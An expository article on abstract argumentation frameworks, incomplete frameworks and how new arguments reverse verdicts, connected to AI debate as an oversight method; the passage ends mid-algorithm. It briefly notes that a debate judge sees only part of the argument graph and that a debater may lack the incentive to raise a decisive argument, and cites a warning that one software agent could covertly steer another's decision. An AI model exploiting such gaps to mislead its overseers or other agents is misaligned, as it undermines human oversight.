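# Verdicts on Partly Explored Argument Graphs: Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks and AI Debate

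## Arguments, attacks and what a verdict depends on

Abstract argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies which claims to accept when the reasons for and against them conflict. It uses a graph in which each point is an argument and each arrow runs from an argument to one that it attacks. A fixed rule then determines which arguments to accept.

The rule treats the graph as complete, which people who have to give a verdict can rarely do. An engineer decides whether to release a program, or a court whether to convict, while there are still arguments that nobody has put forward. Sometimes time runs out, and sometimes, as *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* points out, the evidence behind an argument has not turned up yet. Mailly and Rossit (2020), in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation*, treat the arguments on the table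 as part of a larger "argumentation universe", which contains everything that anyone could still bring in. The judge sees only that part, and the verdict on it can differ from the verdict on the whole universe.

### Dung's framework

Most later work builds on the theory in Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, which opens with an example. Two people, I and A, come from countries at war and dispute whose government is blocking negotiations. I says that talks are impossible because A's government does not recognize I's. A replies that I's government does not recognize A's either. At this point neither has won. Then I adds that A's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognize it and so undercuts A's reply. If the exchange stops there, I wins. Dung wanted a formal account of the old saying behind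 this, "The one who has the last word laughs best".

An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of ordered pairs recording which argument attacks which. In the quarrel, the set of arguments is {i₁, i₂, a}, where i₁ and i₂ are I's two arguments and a is A's reply. The attacks are (i₁, a), (a, i₁) and (i₂, a). The framework leaves out everything else about the arguments, including what they say and how convincing they sound.

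This severe simplification is also why the theory applies so widely. A retrospective published 25 years after Dung's paper under the same title, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, shows that short disputes about vegetarianism, vaccination and the choice of a drug all have the same attack graph, so any result the theory gives for one holds for the others. But someone has to build the graph first. In *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin describe a process with three steps: constructing the arguments and attacks from what is known, evaluating them, and reading off which conclusions follow. The theory covers the second step, and they call it an oversimplification to treat that step as sufficient by itself.

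### A running example

Suppose that a company must decide whether to release a program. The claim at stake is C, "this program is safe to release", and there are five other arguments that bear on it:

- B attacks C: the program crashed during testing.
- D attacks B: the crash came from a faulty test machine.
- E attacks D: the program crashed on a second machine too.
- F attacks C: the program sends passwords unencrypted.
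- G attacks F: the current version encrypts them.

So far the participants have raised only C, B and D. These three arguments and the two attacks among them are the explored part of the graph. The graph also contains E, F and G, which somebody could raise but the judge has not heard.

Dung determines which arguments to accept by first defining which sets of arguments can be accepted together. A set is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself. A set defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. In the explored part, {C} is not admissible, because B attacks C and C does not attack B. {C, D} is admissible, because D attacks B and nothing attacks D.

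In the whole graph, {C, D} is no longer admissible, because E attacks D and neither C nor D attacks E. In fact, no set containing C is admissible, because it would need D to defend C against B, and no argument attacks E to defend D. The set {B, E} is admissible.

An argument graph usually has several admissible sets, always including the empty set, so a judge needs a rule for choosing among them. Such a rule is called a semantics, and the sets it selects are its extensions. The grounded semantics is the most cautious of the standard ones and always selects exactly one set. Baroni and colleagues describe how to find this set in rounds. The first round labels every argument without attackers "in" and everything those arguments attack "out". Each later round labels an argument in if all its attackers are out, and labels whatever that argument attacks out. The process stops when a round adds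 no new labels, and any argument still without a label is undecided. The arguments labeled in make up the grounded extension.

In the explored part, D has no attackers, so D is in and B is out. In the next round, C's only attacker, B, is out, so C is in, and the judge accepts that the program is safe to release. On the whole graph, the first round puts E and G in, and D and F out. B's only attacker, D, is now out, so B is in and C is out.

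| Argument | Explored part (C, B, D) | Whole graph |
|---|---|---|
| C | in | out |
| B | out | in |
| D | in | out |
| E | not yet raised | in |
| F | not yet raised | out |
| G | not yet raised | in |

All three labels in the explored part were correct given what the judge had heard, but E alone reverses them all on the whole graph. F would be a good objection to release, but G defeats it.

Dung defines the grounded extension more compactly. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that a set S defends (this F is a function, not the argument about passwords). The grounded extension is the smallest fixed point of F, meaning the smallest set S for which F(S) = S. We can find it by starting from the empty set, which defends exactly the arguments without attackers, and applying F until the set stops changing. In the explored part, F(∅) = {D}, F({D}) = {C, D} and F({C, D}) = {C, D}, so the grounded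 extension is {C, D}. On the whole graph, the first step gives {E, G} and the second gives {B, E, G}, which no longer changes and is therefore the grounded extension.

### When arguments attack each other in a circle

No argument in the running example ends up undecided. An argument can be undecided only if the graph contains a cycle. Dung illustrates this with the "Nixon diamond", a standard example in the field. One argument is that Nixon was not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and the other is that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. The two arguments attack each other. Since each has an attacker, the first round labels nothing, and both stay undecided.

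Other semantics are willing to take a side. Three of them come up constantly:

- A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that no one can enlarge without losing admissibility.
- A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

The Nixon diamond has two preferred extensions, one for each side, and both are stable. It has three complete extensions: those two and the empty set. (Researchers also call a verdict stable when nothing still to come can change it. That is a different idea from the stable semantics.)

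When a semantics can return several extensions, an argument can be accepted in more than one sense. Credulous acceptance requires it to be in at least one extension, and skeptical acceptance requires it to be in all of them. The medical dispute in the retrospective illustrates the difference with four arguments. The first is for drug D1, based on the guidelines, and the second is for drug D2, based on a recent trial. The third is that the trial had too little evidence behind it, and the fourth is that other experts found the evidence sufficient. The first two attack each other, as do the last two, and the third also attacks the second. This gives three stable extensions. Each argument is in at least one of them but none is in all three, so a credulous judge could endorse either drug, while a skeptical judge could not endorse either.

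The choice of semantics matters even for a skeptical judge. In an example from Baroni and colleagues, arguments a and b attack each other, both attack c, and c attacks d. The grounded extension is empty, because every argument has an attacker. The preferred extensions are {a, d} and {b, d}. Both contain d, because accepting either a or b defeats c, the only attacker of d. A skeptical judge therefore accepts d under the preferred semantics but leaves it undecided under the grounded semantics.

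Under stable semantics, a framework may have no extension at all. For example, a framework of three arguments that attack one another in a ring has none. Every argument then counts as being in every stable extension, because there is no extension that leaves it out. In *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues therefore also study a stricter version of skeptical acceptance, which requires that at least one extension exist.

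None of this affects the program-release example. Dung proved that a framework without an infinite chain of attacks, each argument attacking the one before it, has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. To see why, suppose that the rounds ended with some argument undecided. Its attackers cannot all be out, or it would be in, and none of them can be in, or it would be out. So at least one attacker is undecided too. The same is true of that attacker, and so on without end. In a finite graph such a chain must eventually revisit an argument, which makes a cycle, and the example has none. So C is in on the explored part and out on the whole graph under all four semantics, for credulous and skeptical judges alike, and the verdict reverses only because of what the judge has not heard.

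### How hard it is to compute a verdict

Anyone can work out the labels for six arguments by hand, but on large graphs, especially those with unknown parts, computation becomes a serious obstacle. Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions by how the work needed to answer them grows with the size of the input.

The class P contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Deciding whether an argument is in the grounded extension is in P. Every round either labels a new argument or ends the procedure, so n arguments need at most n + 1 rounds, and each round checks at most n² attacks.

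NP contains questions of the form "is there a …?" for which a program can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, compare it to Sudoku, where a grid that is slow to fill in takes seconds to check. In the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but the number of possible lists makes it hard to find one that works.

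Credulous acceptance under the preferred semantics is a question of this kind. Every admissible set lies inside some preferred extension, so it is enough to find one admissible set that contains the argument. To check a candidate set, a program only has to confirm that no attacks occur within it and that its members counterattack every outside attacker. But 100 arguments have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, more than 10³⁰. The problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for this problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them.

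The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for questions of the form "is it true for all …?". When the answer is no, a single counterexample proves it, and a program can check that counterexample quickly. Skeptical acceptance under the stable semantics is in coNP, because any stable extension without the argument is such a counterexample.

Skeptical acceptance under the preferred semantics is harder. A counterexample is a preferred extension that lacks the argument, but checking one requires another search, to make sure that no larger admissible set contains it. The question is whether, for all admissible sets without the argument, there is a larger admissible set containing that set. Questions that alternate "for all" and "there is" make up the higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy. They resemble asking whether a player has a move that wins against every reply. In the notation for these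 levels, Σ marks a question that starts with "there is", Π marks one that starts with "for all", and the number counts the alternating parts. NP and coNP are the first level.

The table gives an example for each class, from the results that Baumeister and colleagues collected or proved. In the last two examples, some arguments or attacks in the graph may or may not exist.

| Class | Form of the question | Example |
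|---|---|---|
| P | direct computation | Is the argument in the grounded extension? |
| NP | there is | Is it in at least one preferred extension? |
| coNP | for all | Is it in every stable extension? |
| Π₂ᵖ | for all, there is | Is it in every preferred extension? |
| Σ₂ᵖ | there is, for all | Can the unknowns turn out so that it is in every stable extension? |
| Σ₃ᵖ | there is, for all, there is | Can the unknowns turn out so that it is in every preferred extension? |

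These classes describe the worst case, and a particular graph may be much easier. If P equaled NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse into P, and every question in the table would have a polynomial-time method, though not necessarily a practical one. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, as Basu and Sabin report, but there is no public proof either way. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but it does not settle whether P equals NP, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

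### A judge who hears only a few exchanges

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, decides between them after a few exchanges. By design, the judge sees an incomplete graph, since the models could have made many more arguments. If the question is whether to release the program, and the transcript contains C, B and D, the judge has good reason to rule for release. Whether that ruling is right depends on E, which the model arguing against release may have missed, or may have had no room or no incentive to bring up.

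## How one new argument can reverse a verdict

In an argumentation framework, a judge can accept a claim and then have to withdraw it after hearing one more argument, even though no earlier argument has been retracted. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic. In ordinary deductive logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows after someone adds another premise.

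Suppose the participants in the dispute over the program raise C, B, D and E in that order, and the judge works out the grounded extension after each one.

| Arguments raised so far | Grounded extension | Label of C |
|---|---|---|
| C | {C} | in |
| C, B | {B} | out |
| C, B, D | {C, D} | in |
| C, B, D, E | {B, E} | out |

### Counting the attacks

The table follows a parity rule. In a single chain, where each argument attacks the one before it, the last argument has no attacker, so it is in. The argument it attacks is therefore out, the one before that is in, and so on back to the claim. The claim is in if the chain has an even number of attacks and out if the number is odd. Whoever speaks last wins, so a fixed limit on the number of turns can by itself decide the verdict.

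The rule fails as soon as the graph branches. Suppose the judge has heard C and both objections to it, B (the crash) and F (the unencrypted passwords), so C is out. Someone then raises D, which is two attacks away from C and would rescue it if the graph were a single chain. D defeats B, but F still stands, so C stays out until someone also raises G. A single successful objection keeps C out, whatever happens on the other branches. On the whole graph, C would still be out because of B even if G were the last argument raised.

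A weaker rule does hold for branching graphs. Baumann and Ulbricht (2021), in *On Cycles, Attackers and Supporters*, consider the paths of attacks that lead from a new argument to the claim without visiting any argument twice. If all of these paths have odd length, the new argument cannot make a previously unaccepted claim accepted. If all of them have even length, it cannot make a previously accepted claim lose its acceptance. An argument with no path to the claim meets both conditions, so it cannot change the verdict. The result holds for credulous acceptance under the grounded, complete and preferred semantics.

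In the running example, every argument has exactly one path to C. The paths from F and E contain one and three attacks, so F and E can only hurt C, while the paths from D and G contain two attacks each, so D and G can only help it. Whether each argument has any effect depends on the rest of the graph.

The proof for odd paths is constructive. Suppose C is accepted after someone adds an argument x, and x reaches C only by odd paths. Some admissible set then contains C. We start with C, list its attackers, and collect the members of the admissible set that attack them. We then do the same for each collected member until nothing new turns up. Every collected argument has an even-length path to C, so x is not among them. The collected arguments defend one another without x, so C was already acceptable before x was added. For the grounded semantics, Baumann and Ulbricht also show that the defense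 traces back to unattacked arguments.

Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex (2010) had already stated part of this result in *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, namely that a claim in the grounded extension stays there unless the new argument has an odd path to it. Baumann and Ulbricht found an error in the proof, which did not cover the case where an argument reaches the claim only by odd paths but reaches one of the claim's defenders by an even path. The result was correct, and they proved it in a different way.

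The rule gives no answer when a new argument has both odd and even paths to the claim, and it fails for the stable semantics. For example, if two arguments a and b attack each other, {a} and {b} are both stable extensions. If we then add an argument c that attacks only itself, and b attacks c, {a} is no longer stable because it does not attack c. Only {b} remains stable, so a is no longer credulously accepted, even though c has no path to a.

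According to *Dung's semantics satisfy attack removal monotonicity* (2020), removing an attack on an argument never worsens that argument's status under any of Dung's four semantics, including the stable semantics. Equivalently, adding an attack on an argument never improves its status.

### Seven effects of an addition

When a graph can have several extensions, a new argument can move a claim from in to out, and it can also create or remove a choice between extensions. Cayrol and colleagues compare the whole set of extensions before and after a single argument is added, and distinguish seven effects. In the examples below, z is the new argument and the extensions are preferred extensions.

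| Effect | What happens to the extensions | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | none, only the empty one, or several become exactly one, not empty | a and b attack each other; z attacks a | {a}, {b} | {b, z} |
| Restrictive | their number falls, but at least two remain | a, b and c all attack one another; z attacks a | {a}, {b}, {c} | {b, z}, {c, z} |
| Questioning | their number rises to at least two | z and a attack each other | {a} | {a}, {z} |
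| Destructive | nothing remains accepted | a attacks b, b attacks z, z attacks a | {a} | ∅ |
| Expansive | same number, and each new one strictly contains an old one | a and z both attack b | {a} | {a, z} |
| Conservative | no change | a attacks z | {a} | {a} |
| Altering | same number, but some old one is not contained in any new one | z attacks a | {a} | {z} |

B, D and E are all altering under this classification when they arrive in the order of the first table. If F comes next, it is expansive, because the grounded extension grows from {B, E} to {B, E, F}. G then replaces F in the extension, so G is altering too, although C stays out. The categories describe changes to the extensions as a whole, so someone who cares about only one claim still has to check that claim.

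For the grounded semantics, Cayrol and colleagues also worked out when most of these effects occur. Because the grounded extension is unique, an addition is never restrictive or questioning. The other cases depend on what z attacks and what attacks z:

- If the old extension is empty and some old argument attacks z, it stays empty. If no old argument attacks z, then z is accepted along with everything that it goes on to defend, and the change is decisive.
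- If the old extension is not empty and z attacks none of its members, all of them stay in. If the extension defends z, then z joins it, possibly bringing other arguments with it. If not, nothing changes.
- If z attacks every argument that previously had no attacker, and some old argument attacks z, the extension becomes empty. These conditions are both necessary and sufficient for a destructive change.

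The last condition can be easy to meet. When the judge has heard only C, B and D, D is the only argument without an attacker. If a new argument attacks D, and C attacks the new argument, the four arguments form a ring of attacks and all of them are left undecided.

Kampik and Nieves (2019), in *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man*, find such changes troubling. Their example is the ring of three from the destructive row of the table. The judge accepts a, then hears z and accepts neither, so z overturns the verdict without being acceptable itself. In economic models of rational choice, an option that the chooser rejects should not affect the ranking of the others. Kampik and Nieves show that people break this rule by citing a grocery-store study in which a brand of baked beans rose from 19% to 33% of sales after the store added a smaller can that hardly anyone bought, of the same brand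 and at the same price. They warn that one software agent could use this effect to shift another's decision without the other noticing.

They trace the problem to cycles. If a finite graph has no cycles even after a new argument is added, and the new argument is out, the old arguments keep their labels. Without the new argument, every old argument that is out would still have an attacker that is in, and every old argument that is in would still have all its attackers out. The old arguments' labels would therefore be correct without the new argument, and a finite graph without cycles has only one correct labeling. So in the release example, only an accepted argument can reverse the verdict on C.

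### Additions that leave a verdict alone

A judge would save a lot of work by knowing in advance that certain new arguments do not matter. Under the grounded semantics, a new argument cannot affect the label of C if no path of attacks leads from it to C. This is because the label of C depends only on the labels of its attackers, which depend only on the labels of their own attackers, and so on backward through the graph.

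Arguments that attack none of the old ones are a special case. Suppose somebody adds "the crash points to a bug in the program's code", and D attacks this argument because the test machine was at fault. The new argument may end up in or out, but it does not affect the old arguments. In *Expanding Argumentation Frameworks* (2010), Baumann and Brewka call such additions weak expansions and prove monotonicity results for any finite number of new arguments added at once. Under the grounded, complete and preferred semantics, the number of extensions cannot fall and the old arguments keep their status. Cayrol and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a single new argument under the preferred semantics. Each old extension survives, with the new argument added if the extension defends it.

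The stable semantics offers no such protection, as the self-attacking c already showed. The stage semantics does not offer it either. It selects conflict-free sets that, together with the arguments they attack, cover as much of the graph as possible. Here a and b attack each other and b attacks c. Once c is added, {b} covers all three arguments and {a} only two, so {a} is no longer selected under this semantics too. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) uses a self-attacking argument of this kind to show that the stage semantics violates "weak cautious monotony", which allows a judge to drop accepted arguments only if the additions include a new attack on the extension that contained them.

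If a new argument attacks only arguments that the judge has not accepted, everything accepted under the grounded semantics stays accepted, as the conditions above imply. For the preferred semantics, Cayrol and colleagues proved that if the new argument attacks no member of any extension, each old extension lies inside at least one new one. Credulously accepted arguments therefore stay accepted, but skeptically accepted ones may not. For example, let a and c attack each other, and let d attack both c and itself. The only preferred extension is {a}, because c has no defense against d. Now add z, which attacks d. Since z defends c against d, and c can defend itself against a, the extensions become {a, z} and {c, z}. A skeptical judge has to give up a, although no new argument attacks it.

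Cayrol and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. No old argument may have paths of both odd and even length to the same argument. Here d does, because it attacks itself. The condition also requires that z not attack any argument that belongs to every extension.

### New attacks between old arguments

Sometimes, instead of raising a new argument, somebody notices that one existing argument attacks another. *Persistence and Monotony Properties of Argumentation Semantics* (Rienstra, Sakama and van der Torre, 2015) examines when the existing labels remain correct after such a discovery. The answer depends on the labels of the two arguments and on the semantics. The paper covers semi-stable semantics, among others, which selects complete extensions that leave as few arguments undecided as possible.

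| New attack from … to … | Grounded | Complete | Preferred | Stable | Semi-stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| out to out | safe | safe | safe | safe | not safe |
| out to undecided | safe | safe | safe | – | not safe |
| out to in | not safe | safe | safe | safe | not safe |
| undecided to out | safe | safe | safe | – | not safe |
| undecided to undecided | safe | safe | not safe | – | not safe |
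| in to out | safe | safe | safe | safe | not safe |

The dashes mark cases that cannot arise, because a stable extension leaves no argument undecided. The table omits attacks from an argument labeled "in" to one labeled "in" or "undecided", and attacks from an "undecided" argument to an "in" one. These attacks always invalidate the old labels, because no correct labeling allows them.

The most surprising entry is the attack from out to in under the grounded semantics, because it lets a rejected argument change the verdict. In the earlier example, the judge accepts C after hearing C, B and D. Someone then points out that B also attacks D, since a crash caused by the program's own fault is no sign of a faulty machine. B was out and D was in, but they now attack each other. No argument outside the pair defends either of them, so both become undecided, and so does C.

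Under the preferred semantics, {C, D} remains an extension after this change, so the table marks the change as safe. But {B} also becomes an extension, so a skeptical judge can no longer accept C, though a credulous judge still can. Rienstra and colleagues therefore study separately whether a new attack creates new labelings. Under the complete semantics, attacks from out to in and from undecided to undecided can create new labelings while leaving the old ones intact.

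The preferred semantics fails in a different case. If a attacks both itself and b, then a and b are both undecided. Adding an attack from b to a puts b in and a out, so the old labeling is no longer preferred. The semi-stable semantics fails in every case, and sometimes the verdict reverses completely. Suppose a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks itself. Then a is in, b is out and c is undecided. If b also attacks a, the only semi-stable labeling has b in and the other two out, because this leaves nothing undecided.

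Removing an attack can also change the labels, as when a participant concedes that an objection missed its target. Under the grounded, complete and preferred semantics, the labels stay the same if the removed attack comes from an argument that is out, or from an undecided argument and targets one that is out. They may change if the source is in and the target is out, because that attack may be the only reason for rejecting the target.

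Rienstra, Sakama and colleagues later used these tests to classify seven semantics in *A Principle-based Robustness Analysis of Admissibility-based Argumentation Semantics* (2020). In *A Principle-Based Robustness Analysis of Labeling-Based Bipolar Argumentation Semantics* (2025), Al Anaissy, Chen and colleagues added arrows for support as well as attack and compared seven variants of the complete semantics. In all seven, the labels stayed correct after a new attack on a rejected argument or a new support between two accepted arguments. A new support from an undecided argument to a rejected one could make them incorrect in every variant.

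Bistarelli, Santini and Taticchi (2018), in *On Looking for Local Expansion Invariants in Argumentation Semantics*, turned the same idea into a measure of robustness, defined by how many changes a framework can withstand before its extensions change. A judge could use this number to tell a fragile verdict from a solid one, but only for the kinds of change it covers.

### Recomputing only the affected part

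When an addition might matter, the judge has to recompute labels, but not necessarily all of them. Mailly and Rossit note that it is not trivial in general to determine whether an argument keeps its status after an update. However, the judge can quickly find some arguments that certainly keep theirs by tracing the paths of attacks.

In 2011, Liao, Jin and Koons proposed a division-based method that uses this fact. It separates the arguments that the change can reach from those that it cannot, keeps the old labels of the latter, and recomputes the rest. Suppose that the judge has heard everything except E. At this point D, G and C are in, and B and F are out. When someone raises E, the computation proceeds as follows:

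1. Follow the attacks forward from E. They lead to D, then B, then C, so the affected part is {E, D, B, C}.
2. Keep the labels of F and G, which E cannot reach.
3. Find the unaffected arguments that attack the affected part. The only one is F, which attacks C, and its label stays fixed at out.
4. Label the affected part in rounds. E is in, so D is out, B is in and C is out.

This saves the work of labeling two arguments out of six. Alfano, Greco and Parisi later developed incremental algorithms that also use the old labels, which often shrinks the affected part further. Suppose instead that G is the last argument to arrive. Before then, E, B and F are in, and D and C are out. G has paths to F and C, so the division-based method would recompute both. But B attacks C, B is in, and G has no path to B. C must therefore stay out whatever happens to F, and only G and F need new labels. In a large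 graph, any arguments that the change could reach only through an argument fixed in this way also keep their labels.

When there are several extensions, the same approach works on one at a time. The program takes an extension of the unaffected part, keeps its labels fixed, and searches for extensions of the affected part that fit them. This is a form of splitting, which divides a framework into two parts such that the second never attacks the first. *Splitting Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) extends splitting to a setting where arguments rest on explicit assumptions and several arguments can attack jointly. It proves, for example, that any admissible set of the whole framework divides into an admissible set of the first part and an admissible set of the second, once the second part has been adjusted for the arguments accepted and rejected in the first.

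Recomputing only the affected part can save the most work under the semantics that are hardest to compute. If a new argument can reach only 20 of 100 arguments, a search for preferred extensions that tries every subset has about a million candidates to check for each extension of the unaffected part, instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Practical solvers use much more efficient searches, so the real difference is smaller. Recomputing only the affected part may save nothing if the new argument attacks a member of a large cycle, because it can then reach every argument in the cycle and everything the cycle leads to, which may be nearly the whole graph.

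## Possible, necessary and probable acceptance when the graph is incomplete

Recomputing labels deals with a new argument only after it has arrived, but a judge can often foresee what might still come up. In the dispute over the program, suppose the judge has heard C, B and D, and knows that someone is repeating the test on a second machine and that a security review is under way. The judge can guess that E, F and G may follow, without knowing which will. An incomplete argumentation framework describes such a situation by marking each argument and attack as certain or uncertain.

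### Certain and uncertain elements

An incomplete argumentation framework has four parts, written ⟨A, A?, R, R?⟩. A contains the certain arguments, A? the uncertain arguments, R the certain attacks and R? the uncertain attacks. Even a certain attack is missing if either of its arguments is missing.

Deciding for each uncertain element whether it exists produces an ordinary framework, which researchers call a completion. A completion ⟨A\*, R\*⟩ meets two conditions:

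- A ⊆ A\* ⊆ A ∪ A?. It contains all the certain arguments and any selection of the uncertain ones.
- R|A\* ⊆ R\* ⊆ (R ∪ R?)|A\*, where "|A\*" means "keep only attacks between members of A\*". It contains every certain attack whose two arguments are present, and any selection of the uncertain attacks whose two arguments are present.

In the running example, A = {C, B, D} and A? = {E, F, G}. All five attacks are in R, and R? is empty. Each of the three arguments in A? can independently be present or absent, so there are eight completions.

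| E | F | G | Label of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | absent | in |
| absent | absent | present | in |
| absent | present | absent | out |
| absent | present | present | in |
| present | either | either | out (four completions) |

C is in when E is absent and either F is absent or G is present. This holds in three of the eight completions.

A framework with n uncertain elements has at most 2ⁿ completions. It can have fewer, because an uncertain attack cannot exist without the arguments it connects. *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (Mailly, 2020) gives an example with an uncertain argument f, an uncertain attack from f, and another uncertain attack between two certain arguments. This framework has six completions instead of eight, since the attack from f can only occur in completions that contain f.

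The completions cover only the unknowns that somebody has listed. If nobody has thought of an objection to release, no completion contains it, and it could still defeat a claim that is accepted in every completion. The judge also has to know in advance which arguments each unknown would attack, or else list those attacks as uncertain.

The idea came from research on combining several people's views. In 2007, Coste-Marquis and colleagues wanted to merge the argumentation frameworks of agents who disagreed about which arguments attack which, so they introduced partial argumentation frameworks, in which some attacks are uncertain, and the notion of a completion. In 2015, Baumeister, Rothe and colleagues did the same for uncertain arguments, and later work by Baumeister's group combined the two. To merge views in the combined model, Baumeister and colleagues include every argument and attack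 that appears in anyone's framework, mark those that appear in everyone's as certain, and mark the rest as uncertain.

### Four questions

An argument can be in some or all of a framework's extensions, and this can hold in some or all of the completions, which gives four questions about acceptance. These reduce to two in the running example, because no completion has a cycle, so each has a single extension. C is possibly but not necessarily accepted, because it is in the extension of at least one completion but not all of them.

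The four questions can have different answers once there is a cycle. Suppose the judge has heard only C, B and D, and is unsure whether B also attacks D. This gives two completions. As before, {C, D} is a preferred extension of both, but the completion with the attack also has {B} as a preferred extension.

| Question | What it asks about C | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Possible credulous acceptance | Is C in some extension of some completion? | yes |
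| Necessary credulous acceptance | Is C in some extension of every completion? | yes |
| Possible skeptical acceptance | Is C in every extension of some completion? | yes |
| Necessary skeptical acceptance | Is C in every extension of every completion? | no |

A "no" to possible credulous acceptance means that the claim is hopeless however the unknowns turn out. A "yes" to necessary skeptical acceptance means that the judge can accept the claim without resolving any of them, and is one way for a verdict to be stable. The possible versions also make sense when somebody controls the unknowns. A "yes" to possible skeptical acceptance then means that this person can secure the claim by making the right choices. (Control argumentation frameworks develop this idea by separating the elements that an agent controls from those it does not.)

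The stable semantics needs special care, because every argument counts as skeptically accepted in a completion that has no stable extension. Baumeister and colleagues give an example with eight completions, five of which have no stable extension. The argument f is in every stable extension of the other three, so it is necessarily skeptically accepted. If someone in the dispute over the program had made an argument that attacks itself and that nothing else attacks, no completion would have a stable extension, so C and its attacker B would both be necessarily skeptically accepted.

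The stricter version of skeptical acceptance, which requires an extension to exist, avoids this but makes the question harder to decide. Under the stable semantics, necessary skeptical acceptance is coNP-complete without this requirement and Π₂ᵖ-complete with it, because every completion must then have an extension.

### Why unknowns make the questions harder

Baumeister and colleagues worked out the complexity of all these questions. In the table, "known graph" means an ordinary framework without unknowns. Where the entry is not P, the problem is complete for the class shown, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class.

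| Semantics | Credulous, known graph | Possible credulous | Necessary credulous | Skeptical, known graph | Possible skeptical | Necessary skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P | NP | coNP | P | NP | coNP |
| Complete | NP | NP | Π₂ᵖ | P | NP | coNP |
| Stable | NP | NP | Π₂ᵖ | coNP | Σ₂ᵖ | coNP |
| Preferred | NP | NP | Π₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ | Σ₃ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ |

Counting quantifiers explains most of the pattern. The possible version of a question adds "there is a completion" in front of it, and the necessary version adds "for all completions". If the question already starts with the same kind of quantifier, the two merge and the complexity class stays the same. Otherwise the question moves up one level of the polynomial hierarchy.

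Under the preferred semantics, for example, C is possibly credulously accepted if some completion has an admissible set containing C. A program can guess the completion and the set together and check both in polynomial time, so the problem stays in NP. C is necessarily credulously accepted if every completion has such a set. Here "for every completion" comes before "there is a set", and the two can't be merged into a single guess, so the problem is in Π₂ᵖ.

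Possible skeptical acceptance under the preferred semantics is the only problem in the table on the third level. The problem is to decide whether there is a completion in which every admissible set without C is contained in a larger admissible set. In the necessary version, "for all completions" and "for all admissible sets" combine into a single "for all", so unknowns do not raise its complexity class.

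Under the grounded semantics, the labels of a known graph can be computed directly, without quantifying over extensions. Unknowns add a quantifier over the possible completions of the graph, which raises the complexity from P to NP for possible acceptance and to coNP for necessary acceptance. The same is true of skeptical acceptance under the complete semantics, because the grounded extension contains exactly the arguments that all complete extensions share.

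Counting quantifiers shows only that the problems are no harder than these classes. To show that they are as hard, Baumeister and colleagues translate logical formulas into graphs. A simplified version of the translation works for the grounded semantics. Take the formula "(x or y) and (not x or not y)", which is true when exactly one of x and y is true. The graph has these arguments:

- Uncertain arguments X and Y stand for "x is true" and "y is true".
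- Certain arguments X′ and Y′ stand for "x is false" and "y is false". X attacks X′, and Y attacks Y′.
- K₁ stands for "the first bracket fails". X and Y both attack it.
- K₂ stands for "the second bracket fails". X′ and Y′ both attack it.
- T stands for "the formula is true". K₁ and K₂ both attack it.

Each completion corresponds to one way of making x and y true or false. If X is present, nothing attacks it, so X is in and X′ is out. If X is absent, X′ is in. T is in exactly when both K₁ and K₂ are out, which means both brackets hold. This happens in two of the four completions.

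The same construction works for any formula that joins such brackets with "and". T is possibly accepted exactly when some choice of truth values makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is NP-complete. For necessary acceptance, we add an argument that only T attacks. This argument is accepted in every completion exactly when no choice of truth values makes the formula true, and deciding this is coNP-complete.

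None of these graphs contains a cycle, so the verdict for each completion is easy to compute and is the same under all four semantics. The problem is hard only because there are so many completions.

### Solving the questions in practice

Although SAT is NP-complete, programs called SAT solvers handle many large formulas well. Baumeister and colleagues therefore translate in the opposite direction, from graphs to formulas. The three main kinds of variable in their formulas represent whether an argument exists in the completion, whether an attack exists, and whether an argument belongs to the extension. Constraints link these variables. For example, if C and B both exist and B attacks C, the extension cannot contain both.

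For problems in NP or coNP, one call to the solver is enough. To test possible credulous acceptance, the program adds the condition that C is in the extension. Any solution describes a completion and an extension containing C. To test necessary skeptical acceptance, the program adds the condition that C is not in the extension, and the answer is "yes" if there is no solution.

Problems higher up need repeated calls. Baumeister and colleagues use a method called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which solves an easier version of the problem and uses each wrong answer to narrow the search. For necessary credulous acceptance of C under the preferred semantics, it amounts to the following:

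1. Pick a completion that is still under consideration. If none is left, the answer is "yes".
2. Search this completion for an admissible set that contains C. If there is none, the answer is "no".
3. Otherwise, rule out this completion and go back to step 1.

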